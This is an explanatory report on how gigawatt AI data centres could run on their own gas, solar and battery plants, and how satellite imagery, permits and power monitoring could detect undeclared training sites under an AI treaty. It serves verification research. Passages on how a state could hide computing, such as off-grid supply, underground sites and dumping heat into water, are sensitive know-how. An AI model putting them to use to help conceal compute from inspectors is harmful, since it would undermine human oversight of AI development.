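# Off-grid solar, wind and nuclear power for AI data centres, and the traces they leave

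## What a gigawatt of computing needs, and what burning fuel reveals

An AI data centre is a building or campus filled with processors that train and run AI models. The processors turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so the site needs a large power supply and a cooling plant to match. Most data centres buy their electricity from the public grid. Since 2024, a growing number of developers in the United States have installed their own generators, mainly because getting a grid connection is slow. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a mid-2026 survey for the market-intelligence firm Cleanview, found waits of up to seven years for a connection in Virginia. Most of the developers' generators burn natural gas.

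A power plant that burns fuel is hard to overlook, which makes it easier to check for undeclared large-scale computing, for example under a treaty that limits the training of the most capable AI models. Solar panels with batteries, wind turbines and very small nuclear reactors can generate the same electricity without exhaust. A data centre that ran on them might not be harder to find, though, because each of these sources leaves its own traces, which grow with the load.

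### A constant gigawatt

A gigawatt (GW) is a unit of power, the rate at which energy is used or delivered. It equals 1,000 megawatts (MW), and a gigawatt-hour (GWh) is the energy delivered at that rate in one hour. A data centre that draws a gigawatt continuously uses 24 GWh a day, about 2,200 GWh over a 90-day training run, and 8,760 GWh a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia processors usually used as the benchmark for AI chips, at about 130 MW. At that rate, a gigawatt can power about 770,000 of them. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the same gigawatt supports more computing every year.

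A power plant's capacity factor is its average output over a year divided by its rated output. A 1 GW plant with a capacity factor of 25 per cent delivers 250 MW on average, so it takes four such plants to average 1 GW. Overbuild is installed capacity divided by the constant load, which in this case is four. The four plants may still fall short at times, because they could produce 3 GW at noon and nothing at midnight. Availability is the share of hours in a year in which the supply meets the full load. At 99 per cent availability, the supply falls short for 88 hours a year, and at 99.9 per cent for just under nine. Gas engines can have both a high capacity factor and high availability because they can draw fuel from a pipeline whenever it is needed. A source that depends on the weather needs storage, more overbuild or a customer that can tolerate shortfalls.

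AI training needs steady power. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reserve the term "large-scale" for the use of thousands of AI chips over multiple months, and the owner has a strong financial reason to keep them busy throughout. Thomas estimates that an AI data centre can bring in $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt, so each idle hour costs more than a million dollars per gigawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, write that this use would appear in utility records as a high, continuous draw that hardly differs between day and night.

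The load is flat over hours, but from one second to the next it can jump faster than any engine can follow. Analysts at S&P Global call AI training loads "volatile, spiky". Batteries on site absorb the jumps. The jumps hardly affect the size of the supply, which depends on how many gigawatt-hours it must deliver in a day.

Training can also be interrupted. The software saves its state at intervals and can resume from the last saved point, whereas a chatbot that goes offline loses its users. Thomas gives this as one reason why so many of the largest on-site power plants serve training. An operator who lost one day in twenty would finish a ninety-day run about five days late. Availability of 95 per cent is far too low for a commercial cloud, but it may therefore be tolerable for a training run. This tolerance matters most for solar and wind.

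### How much AI computing makes its own power

The industry calls generation "behind the meter" when it is on the customer's side of the utility meter, whether or not the site also has a grid connection. "Off-grid", or islanded, is a narrower term for sites that have no line to the public network and run entirely on their own generators and storage. Published totals mostly count behind-the-meter plants. The first edition of Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, in February 2026, found 56 GW of planned capacity in the United States. Thomas found about 90 GW in the second edition in June, and in October Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* reported that operating capacity had nearly doubled since June.

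Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026) gives later figures and credits Cleanview for those on plants operating or under construction. Martos (2026), of the research group Global Energy Monitor, gets a much larger total because she also counts dedicated plants that are not behind the customer's meter.

| Count | Date | What it covers (United States) | Planned, GW | Under construction, GW | Operating, GW |
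|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | Mid-2026 | Behind the meter, fuel cells included | about 90 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Martos | August 2026 | Gas plants mainly for data centres | 189 | 16.9 | not given |
| Newsroom America | Autumn 2026 | Behind-the-meter gas | over 115 | 15.8 | 4.9 |

The counts are not fully consistent. Doubling June's 2 GW gives 4 GW, not 4.9 GW, and the jump in construction partly reflects different definitions. Thomas's 1.1 GW covers only sites where the power plant itself is being built, while his 7.8 GW for 2027 also includes campuses where work has begun only on the data centre. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is 4 to 5 GW in operation. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) put the world total in March at 2 GW operating and about 114 GW planned, with almost 90 per cent of the projects in the United States.

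Much of the planned capacity may never be built. Announcements and early plans made up sixty per cent of Thomas's total, and more than half of the data-centre projects that Martos tracks have no named maker for their turbines or engines. In July 2026, the risk-analysis firm Occam Edge counted only twelve sites that rely mainly on their own power, with 10.6 GW between them, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers*. Even Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI started up on mobile gas turbines, has since connected to the grid.

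Four makers of gas turbines and engines account for 80 per cent of the generating equipment Thomas could identify. Another 14 per cent is fuel cells, which consume gas without burning it. Developers often promise clean power for later, but they almost always build gas first. The developer Fermi America shows wind turbines and solar arrays in pictures of its Texas campus, but Thomas could find no deal to build them, and the first 2 GW there are all gas.

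### What burning fuel gives away

Small turbines and engines turn perhaps 40 per cent of the energy in their fuel into electricity, so generating a gigawatt takes 2.5 GW of fuel. This is roughly 6 million cubic metres of natural gas a day, or 6 million litres of diesel, which would fill some 170 large road tankers. Burning the gas would release about 12,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a day.

An outside observer can detect this activity in several ways. The exhaust carries carbon dioxide and nitrogen oxides, and diesel adds soot. The fuel has to arrive by tanker or through a pipeline, which needs a route and usually someone's consent. In July 2026, Axios reports, New Mexico's top land official rejected the gas line for Project Jupiter, a 2.5 GW campus for the software company Oracle. About 1.5 GW of the fuel's energy is lost as heat, so stacks and radiators stay hot around the clock. The machines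 stand outdoors in rows and are loud. Neighbours of a Virginia data centre that runs on eight turbines compare them to jet engines, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. When the turbines at an off-grid site in the same state failed for 24 hours in July 2026, the backup diesels brought complaints of burning lungs. Where an air permit is required, the operator has to list the machinery in a public document. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* describes one such permit, which covers 620 gas engines with a combined 2,582 MW for a single OpenAI campus.

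For Thomas's survey, his team read hundreds of permits, securities filings and utility filings, then checked each site on high-resolution Airbus satellite images. Permits often gave the turbine models that press releases left out. The images were sharp enough to count nearly 60 turbines at xAI's two sites, and 18 of a planned 32 engines at a plant in Ohio. These operators were not hiding their plants from the permitting office. A government that wanted to hide a data centre would publish no air permit, whatever the fuel, and an analyst would have to work from the physical signs and the trade in equipment.

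Replacing the engines with solar panels, wind turbines or a nuclear reactor would eliminate the exhaust and the daily deliveries of fossil fuel. The generating plant would still take up land, and someone would still have to order and build it. The computers would still give off a gigawatt of heat.

### Who is looking, and what they make of electricity

A treaty inspectorate could compare each party's declarations with what it finds and, if the treaty allows, visit sites. An intelligence service uses its own satellites, intercepts and informants without asking permission. Open-source analysts work from commercial images and public records. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the research group Epoch AI has used such sources to locate facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, while searching only for large facilities.

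Much of the writing on AI treaties assumes that electricity use will help verify compliance. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods, including energy monitoring and remote sensing, both of which a state can use without the other side's consent. Energy data could come from grid records obtained by spies or from devices that measure activity on the grid, and would give a rough estimate of the computation done. Both sources depend on the data centre using a grid. The paper's list of evasions includes placing the data centre inside a power plant, which is close to off-grid supply. Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful about remote sensing, especially infrared imaging, because large numbers of processors give off heat that is difficult to mask. They acknowledge that a site might escape detection if it is underground or releases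 its heat into a large body of water.

Scher and Thiergart's entry on power analysis covers surveillance of off-grid generation as well as grids. They note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and they think a state could covertly set up hundreds of megawatts with some difficulty. They also expect power to be a weak signal for computing spread over many sites, since a cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 MW. They think satellites could detect the construction of data centres and power plants but probably could not distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards and using the search for hidden buildings as a backup.

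The number of untraced chips would constrain a hidden gigawatt data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after a determined effort to trace owners, and a gigawatt of H100s would require most of them.

Baker and colleagues mainly consider measuring power inside data centres that inspectors already know about, where sensors would help to check whether the electricity used matches the computing declared. These sensors work equally well on grid power and on a private turbine, but they can't help to find an undeclared data centre. Satellite images and open-source information could help with that, but Baker and colleagues class them as supplementary because a determined state could evade them. They add that evading one method may increase exposure to another. For example, someone who builds a data centre under water to hide it from satellites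 may have to hire one of the few firms with experience of such work, whose staff could reveal the project.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found satellite surveillance in six and power monitoring in five. They point out that power monitoring needs the cooperation of utilities, and that anyone can avoid it, at any scale, by generating off-grid. Generating off-grid keeps a site's consumption out of the utility's records, but it doesn't necessarily hide the site, because the electricity still has to come from a plant somewhere, and a gigawatt plant is large.

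### Detection and attribution

Detection means noticing that a site exists, or that someone has ordered the equipment for one. Attribution means establishing that a detected power plant feeds AI computing. An observer can detect a plant without being able to attribute it. Homer City in Pennsylvania, a 4.5 GW gas project in Thomas's survey, is very conspicuous, but in mid-2026 it still had no announced main tenant.

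Detecting a gigawatt of computing in one place should be the easier part. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier, built by Joshua Clymer, that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed those below. This was a single test, and nobody was trying to hide the data centres in it, but a gigawatt is a hundred times that threshold.

The size and steadiness of a load are weaker evidence of what is using the power. A continuous draw of 10 MW could come from a smelter, a paper mill, a chip factory, a hospital campus or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US Energy Information Administration has identified. Those mines average about 75 MW, and the largest reach 500 MW. A gigawatt load has far fewer possible explanations other than AI computing, though a large aluminium smelter is one. Cooling equipment, which open-source trackers use to tell data centres from other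 buildings, narrows the possibilities further but does not prove what the processors inside are doing.

A site is hard to see if an observer would either miss it or mistake it for something else. This standard is generous to whoever is hiding, because a field of solar panels that shows up in every satellite image still meets it if everyone believes the panels power a smelter. Wasil and colleagues ask that a warning be reliable and come early enough that the violator has gained no meaningful advantage. A training run is over in months, but building its power supply may take longer, which gives the observer a second and often better chance to notice.

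## How much solar and storage a constant gigawatt takes

Solar panels produce nothing for about half the hours in a year, but a data centre training AI models draws power around the clock. An off-grid solar supply therefore needs enough panels to collect a full day's energy while the sun is up, and enough batteries to store what the computers will use overnight. Both quantities take only simple arithmetic to calculate. Cloudy weather is harder to plan for because it can last several days, and it accounts for much of the difference between published designs for the same load.

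### From sunlight to steady power

A solar field's rating is its output in full sun, before conversion losses. The unit is the GWdc, after the direct current that panels produce. Full sun means one kilowatt of sunlight per square metre, so a panel that receives 7 kWh per square metre over a day has had the equivalent of seven hours of it. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, modelled off-grid supplies across the continental United States. They deduct 14 per cent for dust, shade, wiring and similar losses. On that basis one GWdc yields, in gigawatt-hours a day,

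Y = 0.86 × H

where H is the number of full-sun hours. Seven is a fair round figure for the yearly average in a Gulf desert, if the panels sit on frames that turn to follow the sun. It gives 6 GWh a day, which is a capacity factor of 25 per cent.

A constant gigawatt uses 24 GWh a day. Four GWdc of such panels would just cover it if all of the energy reached the computers, but some doesn't. Assume that inverters (which turn direct current into alternating current), transformers and cables lose 5 per cent. A lithium battery gives back about 90 per cent of what goes into it. If the batteries carry a load of P gigawatts for D hours a day, the panels have to generate

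G = P × [(24 − D) + D ÷ 0.90] ÷ 0.95

gigawatt-hours a day. In midwinter the night in Abu Dhabi lasts about thirteen and a half hours, and for perhaps half an hour at either end of it the sun is too low for the panels to carry the load alone. That makes D about 14.5 and G about 27 GWh. The field grows from 4 GWdc to 4.5.

The battery has to deliver the load for those 14.5 hours and cover its own losses on the way out, which are about half of the 10 per cent, plus the 5 per cent between the battery and the computers:

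S = P × D ÷ (0.95 × 0.95)

This comes to 16 GWh of storage. A gigawatt of computing would run on 4.5 GWdc of solar and 16 GWh of storage if there were no clouds, seasons or equipment wear. Any capacity beyond that is reserve, and designers disagree about how much to build.

### The Abu Dhabi project

Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state-owned renewable energy company, and the Emirates Water and Electricity Company (EWEC) are building the closest real plant in the emirate's desert. It will pair 5.2 GWdc of panels with 19 GWh of batteries to supply 1 GW around the clock. ESS News' *Masdar, EWEC announce 5 GW/19 GWh solar-plus-storage project in Abu Dhabi* (2025) gives the site as 90 square kilometres and the cost as around $6 billion.

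Modern Power Systems describes a conventional design that uses two-sided panels on frames that follow the sun, and containers of lithium iron phosphate batteries, a durable type common in grid storage. It gives the number of panels as "more than 5.6 million", which looks low. Each panel would have to be rated at about 930 watts, and large panels are usually rated at 600 to 700. The true count is probably nearer eight million.

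The project has 0.7 GWdc of panels and 3 GWh of storage more than the bare minimum above, but ageing will use up most of that margin. Newkirk and colleagues assume that panels lose 1 per cent of their output in the first year and 0.55 per cent in each year after, or some 14 per cent over 25 years. That would reduce the project's panels to the equivalent of 4.5 GWdc. In one of their worked examples, batteries lose 12 per cent of their capacity in 13 years, which would reduce the project's 19 GWh to 16.7 GWh. Unless the owners add equipment later, the ageing Abu Dhabi plant could get through an ordinary night but would have almost no spare capacity for bad weather.

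The solar field needs about six hours of full sun to generate its 27 GWh, and in December it probably gets less. An off-grid version of the plant would then run short. Underground 400-kilovolt lines will connect the actual plant to the emirate's grid, so other power stations can cover a shortfall and other customers can take the summer surplus. The plant has yet to run, so round-the-clock supply is still a design target.

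Masdar broke ground in October 2025 and closed the financing for the $6.1 billion project in July 2026. Norman (2026) reports in *Masdar reaches financial close on ‘round-the-clock’ hybrid solar project with 19GWh BESS* that it had by then named BYD and Sungrow as its suppliers. More recently, Gulf News reported in *Sungrow says first equipment for Masdar's 24/7 solar project is shipped* that the first batch has left China and should reach the site in March. This must mean March 2027, because Sungrow signed its contract only in May 2026. The company hopes everything will be running by the end of the year.

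It is less clear who will use the power. Modern Power Systems reports that it will go to a local data centre as well as to the grid, under a 30-year contract with EWEC. PV Tech's *Masdar hits financial close on 5.2GW/19GWh ‘round-the-clock’ solar-plus-storage project* describes AI data centres as the likely customers but says nobody has announced a formal supply agreement. Although this is probably the most publicised solar plant in the world, an outside analyst still couldn't say for certain which computers it will power.

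### The worst five days

Newkirk and colleagues estimated what an AI data centre would need to run without a grid connection. Their standard case is a site with 100,000 H100s and a design load of about 131 MW. They simulated a year of weather, hour by hour, at 4,317 points across the continental United States. At each point they used a program to search for the cheapest combination of panels and batteries that met the full load in at least 99 per cent of hours. The solar designs have no engines. The batteries are all replaced once, in the thirteenth year of operation.

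Average sunshine is a poor guide to cost. A dry site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California both receive about 5 kWh per square metre a day, yet power costs $0.21 per kilowatt-hour at the first and $0.61 at the second. The sites differ in how much sunlight they get during the worst five-day stretch of the year, which tracks cost much more closely than the annual total does.

The reason is visible in the arithmetic. If A is the size of the field in GWdc and a run of n bad days cuts the daily yield to B, the battery has to start the run with a reserve of about

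R = n × (G − A × B)

on top of what it needs for the night. Take three days on which the yield drops by half, from 6 GWh per GWdc to 3. A field of 5.2 GWdc then generates 15.6 GWh a day against the 27 it needs, and over three days the gap adds up to 34 GWh, nearly twice the Abu Dhabi battery. A field of 9 GWdc generates 27 GWh even on the bad days and needs no extra reserve. Panels can therefore stand in for batteries, as long as the owner accepts that most of them will be useless in good weather.

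The cheapest designs in the study work this way. At a reference site in Albuquerque, peak solar output is about eight times the load, the batteries fill within the first hours of sun, and the plant discards most of its midday power. A design for 50,000 H100s in the southern Californian desert has 447 MW of panels, nearly seven times its design load of 65.3 MW, and batteries that can deliver 264 MW for four hours (1,056 MWh).

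The overbuild is higher still when measured against actual consumption. The design load assumes that every server runs at its maximum on a hot day, plus a 5 per cent margin. Servers in the study average 7.3 kW each, which for this site is about 46 MW, or perhaps 50 MW with cooling. At that load, the overbuild is about nine and the battery holds 21 hours of supply. At the same ratios, a gigawatt of actual draw would take roughly 9 GWdc of solar and 21 GWh of storage, compared with Abu Dhabi's 5.2 GWdc and 19 GWh. The Californian site needs more mostly because it has no grid, though it is also ten degrees further north and has shorter winter days.

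Even these designs may be slightly too small. The simulated year is a "typical" one, assembled from ordinary months, so it tends to leave out the worst weather of a decade. Newkirk and colleagues repeated the sizing with the actual weather of each year from 2010 to 2023 at 28 sites, and found that a system sized for the typical year cost a median 4.5 per cent less than the average for the real years. The cost difference is small, but in a bad winter the smaller system could leave a data centre without power for rather more than 88 hours.

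#### What another nine costs

Engineers count availability in nines: 90 per cent is one nine, 99 per cent is two and 99.9 per cent is three. An extra nine is fairly cheap for a gas plant, because the generators it normally uses also work in cloudy weeks. A solar plant needs extra panels and batteries that are used on only a few days a year, and each additional nine takes more of them than the last.

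To judge how much availability is worth paying for, Newkirk and colleagues value an hour of one chip at its rental price, $2.40. At that price, going from 90 to 99 per cent availability saves computing worth about $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. They tested a site in every climate zone of the country, and this improvement was worth its cost in all of them except Seattle. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent saves only about a tenth as much and wasn't worth the cost at any site. A developer who cared only about the value of computing would therefore accept a few days without power each year.

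The study's main result depends on the same rental price. Chips sit idle while a site waits for power, and a year's delay for 100,000 of them costs $2.1 billion. If delay is ignored, gas is usually cheaper than solar for a large site. In eastern Colorado, gas becomes cheaper above about 30 MW. When the cost of delay is included, solar is cheaper in 85 per cent of locations if a gas plant takes four years to deliver, and in 55 per cent if it takes three.

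This depends heavily on the assumption that a solar plant takes 24 months to permit and build. Newkirk and colleagues took that figure from Baranko and colleagues (2024) and confirmed it with industry experts. A much larger plant in Abu Dhabi will soon test the assumption. If it is finished when Sungrow hopes, it will have taken about 26 months from groundbreaking and nearly three years from its announcement in January 2025.

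The gas side of the comparison is weaker because the study covers only turbines, for which it predicts long queues, and leaves reciprocating engines for future work. Developers have avoided these queues by using engines, small turbines and fuel cells. OpenAI's Texas permit, for example, includes 620 gas engines. The winning solar designs keep the power as direct current from the panels to the data hall, which saves 18 per cent on average but relies on some equipment that nobody yet makes at scale.

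Cost may be less of an obstacle outside the United States. In the model, solar power in West Texas costs $0.27 per kilowatt-hour. The Abu Dhabi project's $6.1 billion, spread over 25 years at the study's 7 per cent discount rate, comes to about $0.06 per kilowatt-hour before upkeep and battery replacement. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Abu Dhabi project is backed by a grid and the study uses American construction costs, but sunshine alone can't explain such a wide gap. Six billion dollars is about half of what Thomas thinks a gigawatt AI data centre can earn in a year, so a government that had already obtained the chips could afford the panels.

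### Land

Newkirk and colleagues allow 4.17 acres for each megawatt of panels, or 16.9 square kilometres per GWdc, based on surveys of American solar farms. At that rate, Abu Dhabi's 5.2 GWdc would need 88 square kilometres, within a few per cent of the announced 90. The agreement is reassuring because the two numbers come from different continents and different kinds of source. Anyone who knows a solar farm's capacity can therefore estimate its land area, and vice versa.

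*AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (Reinhardt, 2025) reproduces the best-known picture of an off-grid AI site, which comes from Baranko and colleagues. Reinhardt, a former supercomputer designer, has a stake in the idea because his company, XFR, develops software for such sites. The pictured design supplies 500 MW, enough for about 360,000 H100s, with 90 per cent of the energy from solar and 10 per cent from gas. Its solar fields cover 19.7 square miles (51 square kilometres), which would hold about 3 GWdc at 4.17 acres per megawatt. Reinhardt's count of roughly five million panels gives the same figure if each is rated at 600 watts.

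Scaled to one gigawatt of constant load, the designs compare as follows.

| Design | Panels, GWdc | Storage, GWh | Land, km² | What fills the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi project | 5.2 | 19 | 90 | Public grid |
| Reinhardt, after Baranko and colleagues | about 6 | not given | 102 | Gas, 10 per cent of energy |
| Newkirk and colleagues, southern California, per GW of design load | 6.8 | 16 | 116 | Nothing |
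| The same, per GW of average draw | about 9 | about 21 | about 150 | Nothing |

Panel density is about the same in all four rows. The land area differs because the overbuild differs, and the overbuild depends on winter sun, the allowance for cloudy weeks and whether another source can take over when the batteries are empty. Part of the spread comes only from how the gigawatt is defined, since the last two rows describe the same plant. A figure for land per gigawatt can be off by a third if that definition is missing.

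A sensible estimate for the solar field at a good desert site is 90 to 150 square kilometres. The low end is one and a half times the area of Manhattan. The area needed rises quickly in cloudier or more northern places, and it would be far larger in the Californian fog belt, where power costs nearly three times as much as in Colorado. In Reinhardt's 500 MW example, the batteries take up 0.12 square miles and the gas plant 0.04, together less than 1 per cent of the total area.

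Reinhardt reports that Baranko and colleagues found room for more than 1,200 GW of such sites in the south-western United States alone. An inspector watching every place where one could be built would have to cover a large area of desert, though each site would be enormous.

### The last few per cent

Most designs for off-grid solar include some gas engines. Reinhardt's reason is that rare stretches of bad weather make each further hour of solar supply need more batteries than the one before. Letting gas provide the last 10 per cent avoids much of that storage. The engines still need nearly as much capacity as the load, because they must power the whole site when the batteries run out on the fourth dark day. A one-gigawatt solar data centre would therefore have close to a gigawatt of gas engines sitting idle for most of the year.

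It would also burn about 220 million cubic metres of gas a year and emit about 440,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. These figures assume the fuel consumption given earlier for small turbines and engines, and an output of ten per cent of a gigawatt-year, equivalent to 36 days at full power. The site would still need a pipeline or a large store of liquefied gas. Its exhaust would appear in bursts, mostly in winter and under cloud, when satellites that measure gases by reflected sunlight detect least.

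If the panels and batteries meet demand in 99 per cent of hours, diesel engines have to run for at most 88 hours a year, which takes up to 22 million litres of fuel, or about 620 road tankers. Ordinary data centres have diesel generators too. Newkirk and colleagues give 72 hours of fuel at full load as the standard reserve for critical sites, and 200 to 500 hours a year as the usual American limit on running backup generators. The solar site's engines would therefore run for less time than the rules allow at a data centre on the public grid. Their combustion signature would look like that of a normal data centre, so an analyst could not use it to tell that the site makes its own power.

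An operator who wants no combustion can add storage. One more day of full supply takes about 27 GWh, more than the Abu Dhabi battery holds. Adding panels is often the better buy. In the worked example, going from 5.2 to 9 GWdc covers three half-dark days without extra batteries but takes another 64 square kilometres. Wind turbines can help where the wind blows at night and in winter. A plant could also, in principle, turn surplus summer power into hydrogen and burn or convert it months later.

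The remaining choice is to let the computers stop. On Thomas's revenue estimate, each 1% of hours lost costs a gigawatt site $100–120 million a year. A commercial operator would care about that loss but might well accept it. A government running a secret training programme would care little about the money and more about how much the lost hours delay the run.

The annual figure can mislead here because the missing hours bunch together in the cloudy season. A 90-day run might lose no time in summer but could lose several days in midwinter. If all 88 missing hours of a 99 per cent design fell within one run, that run would end less than four days late. Newkirk and colleagues add that batteries give operators hours of warning, in which they can drop less important work first, so a site that adjusts its load to the weather would do better than their model, which assumes a constant load.

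I would not use this reasoning to justify availability as low as 90 per cent. A design that fails for 876 hours a year, mostly in winter, could lose a third of a badly timed training run.

### What anyone has built

In theory, a gigawatt of AI computing could run on solar power with no engines, or with engines that rarely start. But Reinhardt wrote in August 2025 that he knew of no data centre operating this way, though he said his information might be incomplete. Apple describes its data centres as running on renewable energy, but they draw it through the grid from plants elsewhere. The Moro Hub data centre in the Gulf was announced as solar-powered with batteries, but Reinhardt could find few details of how it operates.

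The idea is still far from proven, and he proposes testing it in stages. He would start with a large solar farm, to work on the known problems of running one, and then build an off-grid plant that powers cryptocurrency miners instead of an AI data centre. Next would be an AI site of about 1 MW, run for several months, then one of 10 MW and one of 100 MW, each tested with deliberate faults and sudden swings in load. A gigawatt site would be ten times larger than the last of these. The panels and batteries are mature products, but he considers the software and control equipment unproven. They would have to keep millions of devices working together without a large grid to steady them, and solar farms of this size have already caused disturbances on the grids of California, Texas and Australia.

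The large private power plants now planned do little to fill the gap. Solar and everything else make up at most 6 per cent of the equipment identified in Thomas's survey, which is mostly gas machines and fuel cells. Reinhardt attributes the reluctance to use solar to habit, since data-centre operators have always bought firm power from a utility and distrust a source that varies with the weather. Land and money probably matter too. A developer with a gas pipeline nearby can fit a gigawatt of engines on a small fraction of a square kilometre.

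Even the Gulf is building gas plants as well as solar. Modern Power Systems reports that EWEC and the Abu Dhabi energy company TAQA have closed the financing for a 1 GW gas plant in the same region as Masdar's solar field, to supply data-centre projects. Excluding fuel, the gas plant will cost 3.6 billion dirhams (about $1 billion), a sixth of the price of the solar project.

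## Solar fields and battery yards in satellite images

Satellites photograph the world's deserts every few days and the images are free to the public. Several research groups have trained software to detect solar panels in them. A solar field large enough to power a gigawatt of computing covers 90 to 150 square kilometres, so someone will almost certainly map it. An observer still has to determine whether it is an ordinary solar park or the power supply of an undeclared data centre.

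### How panels look from orbit

Solar panels stand in straight parallel rows, grouped into blocks with sharp corners and service roads between them. The panels look dark blue or nearly black against sand, and in the near infrared they are much darker than healthy crops. In *A global inventory of photovoltaic solar energy generating units*, Kruitwagen, Story and colleagues (2021) tested which parts of the spectrum their software relied on and found that bands outside human vision carried important information, so a trained program might do better than a person at spotting panels.

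The *Global 10m Resolution PV Power Plant Dataset (2019-2025)*, from the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology (SIAT), describes an index that scores each pixel by its reflectance. Solar panels and other surfaces form two clusters of scores, and the software sets a dividing line between them, which varies with the local soil and vegetation.

Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. They send out microwaves and record the echo. A solar field's rows of metal frames and tilted glass scatter the waves differently from bare ground. The echo also depends on the angle between the rows and the satellite's path, so the same field can look bright on one pass and dull on another.

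Comparing images from different dates helps rule out lookalikes. A dark lake bed or a cluster of greenhouses can resemble panels in a single image, but a solar farm appears block by block over several months and then looks much the same in every season.

How much of this an analyst can see depends on resolution, the width of ground that one pixel covers. *Automated Extraction of Energy Systems Information from Remotely Sensed Data* (2022) lists Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites at 10 to 20 metres with a pass every five days, and the American Landsat satellites at 15 to 30 metres with a pass every 16 days. The sharpest commercial images reach 0.3 metres. A 10-metre pixel covers 100 square metres, so the 90 square kilometres of the Abu Dhabi project will fill

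90,000,000 ÷ 100 = 900,000 pixels

in free Sentinel-2 images. The rows are only a few metres apart, so each pixel blends panel and ground and the rows themselves are invisible. Nobody needs to see a row to notice a dark patch nearly ten kilometres across.

Sentinel-2 will pass over the site about 160 times in the 26 months between groundbreaking and planned completion. If the builders install the panels evenly over 18 of those months, they will cover about 0.8 square kilometres between passes, changing about 8,000 pixels. Clouds will spoil few images because places that suit off-grid solar have mostly clear skies.

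### Three inventories of the world's solar farms

Kruitwagen and colleagues at Oxford built their inventory of solar sites from satellite images taken between June 2016 and September 2018. They trained a neural network on solar farms that volunteers had outlined on OpenStreetMap. The network searched 10-metre Sentinel-2 images and 1.5-metre SPOT images and marked every pixel that seemed to contain a panel. Other programs discarded false hits, in part by checking whether a patch still looked like panels at other dates, and people checked the remaining candidates. The final inventory contains 68,661 sites in 131 countries, including off-grid ones.

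A search's precision is the share of the sites it marks that are solar farms, and its recall is the share of all solar farms that it marks. For sites larger than 10,000 square metres (about 600 kilowatts), the Oxford inventory reached a precision of 98.6 per cent and a recall of 90 per cent. The hand-checking partly explains the high precision.

The Oxford team searched only land within 7 kilometres of where people live, which is 48.4 per cent of the Earth's land surface. They justified this limit because the area held 99.9 per cent of the capacity in their validation set. However, that set started from plants in a public database, so it is poor evidence about plants whose owners would keep them out of such a database.

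*Global Renewables Watch* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) covered the whole world, with no population limit. The team, from Microsoft, The Nature Conservancy and the satellite company Planet, ran its software over Planet's worldwide mosaic for the second quarter of 2024, at 4.7 metres per pixel, then dated each site by checking quarterly mosaics back to late 2017. They found 86,410 solar sites, as well as wind turbines. Renting computers for the worldwide search cost at most $2,014, not counting the images, so a small research group could afford the computing needed to repeat it.

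On the Oxford test set, the software found only 19.6 per cent of solar sites, and only 50.9 per cent of the sites it marked were real. Measured by area, it found 80.3 per cent of the panels, and 57.7 per cent of the area it marked was panels. A small site counts as much as a large one in the number of sites but adds almost nothing to the total area. The software therefore probably misses many small sites, or breaks them up, but captures most of the large ones. If it recognised 80 per cent of the Abu Dhabi field, it would mark 72 square kilometres, an area too large for an analyst to overlook.

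The Solar Asset Mapper, from the non-profit TransitionZero, is the most current of the three inventories. It uses Sentinel-2 images and builds on the Oxford method, according to Enlit World's *TransitionZero launches open access solar asset mapper*. TransitionZero's *Spain's solar surge and the case for energy resilience* (2026) presents the edition for the first quarter of 2026, which contains more than 108,000 sites in 191 countries with a combined capacity of 1,331 GW. In late 2024, TransitionZero put the detection error rate at under 0.5 per cent, presumably meaning the share of detected sites that are false, which would make it a measure of precision.

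A rough check against official figures for Spain suggests that the Mapper doesn't miss much. It finds 46 GW, against an official total of about 50 GW. TransitionZero attributes the gap to 9.3 GW of rooftop and other small systems below the Mapper's threshold. Without those systems the official total would be about 41 GW, so the Mapper seems to overestimate the capacity of some sites or to detect some of the larger rooftop systems.

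| Inventory | Images | Solar sites | Smallest site sought | Precision | Recall | Age of newest images at publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruitwagen and colleagues | 10 m and 1.5 m | 68,661 | 10 kW (accuracy figures for sites over 10,000 m²) | 98.6% | 90% | 3 years |
| Robinson and colleagues | 4.7 m | 86,410 | 10,000 m² | 50.9% of sites, 57.7% of area | 19.6% of sites, 80.3% of area | 9 months |
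| TransitionZero | 10 m | over 108,000 | 1 MW | over 99.5% | not given | 5 weeks |

The Abu Dhabi field is 9,000 times the size of the smallest sites that Robinson and colleagues look for. The weak point of these inventories is that they record a site only once it has panels, whereas a person looking at the same images could notice the cleared ground and new roads earlier. When Kruitwagen and colleagues compared their dates with American records, theirs were on average only two months before the reported start of operation.

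### Counting battery containers

None of the three inventories maps batteries. The battery yard in Reinhardt's design, scaled up to a gigawatt, would cover only about 0.6 square kilometres, or 6,000 pixels in an image with 10-metre pixels. At that resolution it would look like a patch of industrial ground, with individual containers too small to make out. In a half-metre commercial image, the containers appear as rows of identical boxes that a viewer can count.

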